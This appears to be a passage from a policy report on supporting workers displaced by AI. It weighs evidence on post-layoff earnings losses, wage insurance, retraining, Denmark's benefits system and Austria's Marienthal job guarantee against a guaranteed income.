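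The best single indicator would be the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. Unlike the unemployment rate, it includes people who have given up looking for work, and it does not fall just because the population ages. A decline lasting several years while output kept growing would look very different from a recession, when output and employment fall together.

Other evidence would have to be consistent with this. Job searches would lengthen in the occupations that displaced people move into, such as care work or the building trades, and pay there would fall as newcomers competed for jobs. Retrained workers would do no better than similar people who had not retrained. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest a rough benchmark for a severe shock, in which unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI doubles from 3% to 6%. They could detect a smaller rise with their data, but had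 not found one as of early 2026.

If a guaranteed income started only when employment among people aged 25 to 54 fell below a set level, the trigger would largely miss people in their early twenties, whose prospects have worsened most so far. It would need a second threshold for this younger group, which would also have to count those who stay in education because they cannot find work.

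## How displaced workers fare and what support tied to work achieves

Workers who lose a long-held job usually lose far more than the pay they miss while unemployed, because their next job tends to pay less and the gap can last for many years. Any alternative to a guaranteed income has to address both losses.

### What a lost job costs

Economists measure the earnings lost to a layoff by comparing displaced workers with similar workers who kept their jobs. Suppose both groups earn $50,000 before the layoff, and five years later the displaced workers earn $46,000 and the others $54,000. The layoff then costs each displaced worker $8,000 a year, though their own pay has fallen by only $4,000.

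Most studies look at mass layoffs, because an employer who dismisses one person may have picked the least productive, while an employer who lays off a third of the staff has to let good workers go too. These studies can still overstate how much displaced workers lose, because many compare them with people who stayed employed for years afterwards, and those people were luckier than average.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used Pennsylvania records to follow workers who had been at a firm for at least six years and lost their jobs as the state's heavy industry shrank in the 1980s. Six years later, these workers still earned about 25% less than expected. Couch and Placzek (2010) repeated the study in Connecticut, where the economy was healthier, and found a long-run earnings loss of 13% to 15%.

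Davis and von Wachter (2011) added up the earnings American men lost over the 20 years after losing a job, giving less weight to later years. The loss equaled 1.4 years of their former pay if national unemployment was below 6% when they lost the job, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. The lower figure is the better guide to a layoff today.

Lower hourly pay accounts for most of the lasting loss in earnings, as Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury found in *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, a study of people displaced in the Great Recession. In the version published in 2020, they attributed more than half of the fall in wages to the loss of a good match between worker and employer. In Germany, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023) attributed more of the loss to moves to firms that pay all their workers less. In both studies, displaced workers changed employer and ended up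 worse off, so more job switching is good news only if workers choose to switch.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in displaced workers' earnings to technological change. They used online vacancies to measure how fast each occupation's demand for computer and software skills grew between 2007 and 2017, then compared the earnings losses of people displaced from different occupations. The Stone Centre's summary of the research, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, attributes the result to people leaving the occupations that changed most. For example, a bookkeeper who cannot use the new software takes a lower-paid job that still uses her old skills.

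The 45% figure is for office software in the years before ChatGPT. AI could make such losses larger by changing more occupations at once, or smaller if it helps newcomers do skilled work with less training.

### How much of the loss $1,000 a month would replace

Suppose a worker is 50, earns $4,000 a month and plans to retire at 65. She is laid off and spends six months without a job, losing $24,000 in pay. She then finds a job at $3,400 a month, and the $600 gap lasts until she retires. The gap adds $3,600 to her losses in the first year and $7,200 in each of the next 14, for a total loss of $128,400. Discounting later losses by 5% a year brings the total to about $99,000, or two years' pay, which is within Davis and von Wachter's range.

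| Support, starting at the layoff | Total by age 65 | Share of the $128,400 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month for three years, from outside funds | $36,000 | 28% |
| $1,000 a month for 15 years, from outside funds | $180,000 | 140% |
| $1,000 a month for 15 years, minus a 25% tax on all earnings | $32,100 | 25% |
| Half the wage gap for the first two years in the new job | $7,200 | 6% |

The $180,000 in the second row would not narrow the gap between her and colleagues who kept their jobs, because they would receive it too. The third row adds the tax. Her net gain is $1,000 a month with no job, $150 a month when she earns $3,400, and nothing when she earns $4,000. A UBI funded by a flat tax replaces a share of a lost wage equal to the tax rate, whatever the size of the payment. It would therefore protect most displaced workers less well than a benefit designed for them, provided that they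 could get that benefit.

### Wage insurance

The last row of the table follows the rules of a wage insurance scheme within Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), an American programme that ran from 1962 to 2022 for people who lost jobs because of foreign competition. From 2009, workers from approved workplaces could claim wage insurance if they were at least 50 when they started a new job and earned no more than $50,000 in it. The government paid up to half the gap between the old and new wage for up to two years, with a usual limit of $10,000.

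Wage insurance should lead displaced workers to search harder and accept lower offers, whereas a guaranteed income can make them choosier. If a worker who used to earn $4,000 a month is offered a job at $3,000, wage insurance that covers half the loss would bring her income to $3,500 if she takes the job but pay nothing if she refuses it. A guaranteed income would pay her the same amount either way.

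Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit as a natural experiment. Using records of 76,500 workers, they compared people displaced just after turning 50 with people displaced when somewhat younger. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the researchers subtracted the change at 50 among workers whose TAA applications the government had rejected.

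| Outcome | Workers just too young | Effect of eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Having a job during the first two years | Not given | 8 to 17 percentage points higher |
| First spell without a job | About 18 months | 3 months shorter |
| Earnings over four years, without the subsidy | $68,630 | $18,260 higher |
| Finding any job within four years | 80% | No clear change |
| Changing industry within three years | 63% | No clear change |

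People returned to work sooner without settling for visibly worse jobs. Some may have accepted lower pay, but they seem to have made up for it by avoiding a long gap in employment, which employers dislike. The scheme's backers also hoped it would move people into growing industries, but it did not. The margin of error on changes of industry is about 8 points either way, so a modest effect is possible. A 50-year-old may also have less reason than a 30-year-old to start again in a new industry.

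The scheme appears to have paid for itself. Hyman and colleagues estimate that payments and administration cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, while higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits saved the government about $10,800. Earlier schemes in Canada and Germany had much smaller effects. Canada required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and Germany required them to apply before starting the new job.

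The American results were similar in counties with high and low unemployment, so the scheme did not depend on a strong local economy. But wage insurance pays nothing to people who find no job, and a fifth of the workers just too young for the scheme found none in four years. The scheme was also small enough, covering fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims, that eligible workers could find jobs faster without noticeably slowing anyone else's search. In a national scheme with few vacancies, much of the gain could come from participants taking jobs that other job seekers would have got.

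### Retraining

TAA mainly offered training courses, with up to three years of extended unemployment benefits for people who took one. Between 2009 and 2022, the programme spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers, or about $27,000 each.

An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants earned less than a comparison group even in the fourth year, and the evaluators estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. But workers who sign up for a long course may already have worse prospects than those who don't, and matching the two groups on their records cannot fully correct for that.

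Hyman made a better comparison in 2018, using differences between the government investigators who decided whether foreign competition had caused each layoff. Some investigators approved more applications than others, so workers whose cases went to lenient ones were more likely to get help, for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Approval raised workers' total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, though the yearly gain had faded by the end. In the hardest-hit regions, it also made them more likely to change industry or move away.

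Training is slower than wage insurance because it keeps people out of work while they study. In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) found in Virginia that the two may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. Training at least addresses outdated skills, the problem that Braxton and Taska identified. When a hospital can't find technicians, a course for laid-off clerks fills posts that would have stayed empty, but where ten trained people already apply for each post, another course mostly changes who gets hired.

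### Denmark's bargain

Denmark tries to protect workers without protecting their particular jobs. Employers can dismiss staff fairly easily. Unemployed members of an unemployment insurance fund receive up to 90% of their former pay for up to two years, though a cap makes the share much lower for high earners. In return, they have to look for work, attend meetings and take part in training or work placements.

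The Danish system also makes quitting less risky than it is in the United States. Someone who leaves a job without good reason usually waits only three weeks for benefits, and health care doesn't depend on an employer. Denmark has therefore made income depend less on keeping a particular job, while still requiring people to look for work.

In 2023, Bertheau and colleagues compared displaced workers in seven European countries using the same method. Earnings losses were smallest in Denmark and Sweden and about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Countries that spent more on training and job-search help tended to have smaller losses, but a comparison of seven countries that differ in many other ways can't prove that the help was the cause.

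Danish experiments provide stronger evidence. In the winter of 2005–06, the authorities randomly assigned newly unemployed people in two regions to early, frequent meetings and compulsory programmes. Graversen and van Ours (2008) found that these people got jobs at a 30% higher rate than the control group. Part of the effect seems to have come from the threat of the compulsory programme, since some people found work before it began.

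This success came partly from making it harder for other job seekers to find work. Gautier and colleagues (2018) found that unemployed people in the same regions who had not joined the scheme took longer to find work after it started. Their model implies that extending the scheme nationwide would do more harm than good, although comparing participants with non-participants would suggest the opposite. Job-search duties can help employers fill vacancies faster, but they create few new ones.

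Classroom training in Denmark did more to help people move into new occupations. Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2023) estimated its effect from differences in how readily caseworkers send people on courses, much as Hyman had used differences between investigators. Training raised employment by 25% two years after a job loss. The gains were larger for workers exposed to competition from abroad.

Denmark spends about 2% of national output on training and job-search programmes, compared with about 0.1% in the United States. Brookings' *Automation and AI will disrupt the American labor force* reports that the American share had fallen to less than half its 1985 level by 2016. If suitable jobs became scarce, Danish benefits would still support people for up to two years, but requiring them to look for work would achieve little.

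### A guaranteed job

A job guarantee keeps income tied to work by creating jobs. From October 2020 to March 2024, Austria's employment service offered a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The town includes Marienthal, where sociologists in the 1930s documented the effects of mass unemployment on the community after the local factory closed.

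Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, sorted the first 62 participants into 31 pairs of similar people and randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months before the other. By February 2021, the early group had been employed for 53% of the days since the programme began, compared with 6% for the late group. Their average monthly income was €1,280, compared with €888 for the late group. They also reported more activity and more recognition from others, two of the benefits of work that the sociologist Marie Jahoda described after the original Marienthal study. Physical health did not clearly change.

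The late group soon received jobs too, so Kasy and Lehner also compared participants with 71 long-term unemployed people in similar towns. The improvements largely persisted a year later. Only about a third of the people they approached in those towns answered the survey, so this comparison is weaker than the randomised one.

Participation was voluntary, but nobody who completed the training turned down a job. Of 112 eligible people, 45 went to work for a new social enterprise, 22 took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers and 13 found unsubsidised ones. Some entered different kinds of work. INET Oxford, the institute where Lehner then worked, reported that a man who had spent 38 years at a chemical company renovated buildings and then arranged a warehouse job.

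A job guarantee could put other people out of work if its workers took business from local firms. In the town studied, long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points and total unemployment by about one point, compared with a weighted average of similar towns. But around three in ten comparison towns did at least as well on total unemployment relative to their own weighted averages, so chance could explain that result. The data rule out the loss of one existing job for every job created, but not smaller losses. *Basic Income and Job Guarantee* (Kasy, 2025), a set of slides, lists a small rise in short-term unemployment.

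By INET Oxford's figures, the Marienthal programme's gross cost was €29,841 per participant per year, about what a year of unemployment costs Austria. The version of *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026) accepted by a journal in February puts the cost at €237 per participant per month, evidently after savings elsewhere, and participants' income gain at €102. The programme is poor value as a way of raising incomes, since it spends €2.32 for every €1 that participants gain. The case for it has to rest partly on the benefits of having a job and on the gardens, repairs and care that the workers provided.

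A larger Austrian programme shows that guaranteed jobs can lead to ordinary ones. It paid the full wages of long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over for up to two years. Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2026), in *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, used the age limit to estimate its effect. Two years after the programme ended, participation had raised unsubsidised employment by 43 percentage points. Most of the gain came from moves to new firms and industries, a kind of move that American wage insurance had not increased. The study found no sign that participants displaced other workers.

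A job guarantee depends less on employers having vacancies than the other three approaches do. A national version would still need useful work for millions of people and staff to supervise them, and Kasy himself asks whether the programme could grow beyond a pilot. If machines could do most of the tasks more cheaply, the government would be paying mainly for the routine and social contact that jobs provide.

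### The proposals of 2026

According to Brookings, AI's effects on jobs were barely on the American policy agenda until this year. Several groups have since proposed extending help for displaced workers. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, combines federal wage insurance with a national minimum unemployment benefit that more workers could claim. Benefits would last longer during disruption, and support would expand automatically when layoffs rose.

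The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, published its plan, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, in November. The plan argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of job loss does not justify delay. The organisation's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* casts doubt on whether the present system could support millions of displaced workers at once.

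Robert Litan, who helped develop the idea of wage insurance in the 1980s, sets out a costed scheme in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which he presents as protection against AI's disruption of the job market. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, would have trade unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. Part of this idea already operates in Denmark, where many insurance funds have ties to unions.

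Anthropic has proposed tiers of measures, with stronger ones for greater disruption. Only the highest tier addresses a break between work and income. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) also considers several futures, with scenarios that combine different amounts of growth, job displacement and inequality. This approach suits the evidence so far, which shows less hiring of young people in exposed jobs but no general wave of layoffs. However, it requires governments to notice in time when one tier's measures have stopped working.

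### Whom the conditions leave out

Supporters of a guaranteed income reply that conditions exclude people who need help, and the experience of TAA supports this. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. Workers or their representatives had to petition the government, and investigators then had to separate the effects of trade from those of automation and other changes. They approved about 61% of petitions over the programme's life. Similar workers got different decisions from different investigators, and Hyman's natural experiment depended on this variation.

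A programme for AI layoffs would face a harder version of this problem. Suppose an insurer cuts 100 claims staff after losing customers, opening an office abroad and buying an AI system. Nobody can say which of them lost their jobs to the AI, and the company has reason to give the explanation that suits it. All 100 still have to pay rent, whatever the cause. The Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* draws on TAA's failures to argue that help should be fast, match the scale of the disruption and respect workers' choices.

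This is a decisive objection to testing why a job disappeared, but governments can drop that test without paying everyone. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for stronger support for people who lose a job "for any reason". Denmark's benefits already work much like this. An insurance office would need to confirm only that the claims clerk had lost her job, which is far easier than finding out why.

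Even then, unemployment insurance would miss new graduates and others with no job to lose. Equitable Growth argues that people entering or re-entering the workforce also need to be able to search properly for work. A government could create a benefit for them too, but each new category would add another eligibility test that some people would narrowly fail. The Economic Security Project's *Five places to start on the AI transition* therefore proposes an income floor and health cover that doesn't depend on a job, alongside better unemployment insurance. But Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's brief notes that residence rules for a universal payment might exclude more people than work-history rules do now.

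The case for removing work conditions becomes much stronger when there are too few jobs. If 100 people are looking for work and employers have 40 vacancies, a duty to search can affect who gets the jobs, but 60 people will still need an income. Wage insurance would pay them nothing, retraining would prepare them for jobs that don't exist, and Danish benefits would run out after two years. The government could offer them cash or a public job. A Marienthal job costs about €30,000 a year before savings, roughly twice the €14,400 a year that recipients got in the German basic income trial. Cash is the better use of public funds for someone who mainly needs money, but the job may be worth the extra cost for someone who has spent years out of work and wants to be useful again.
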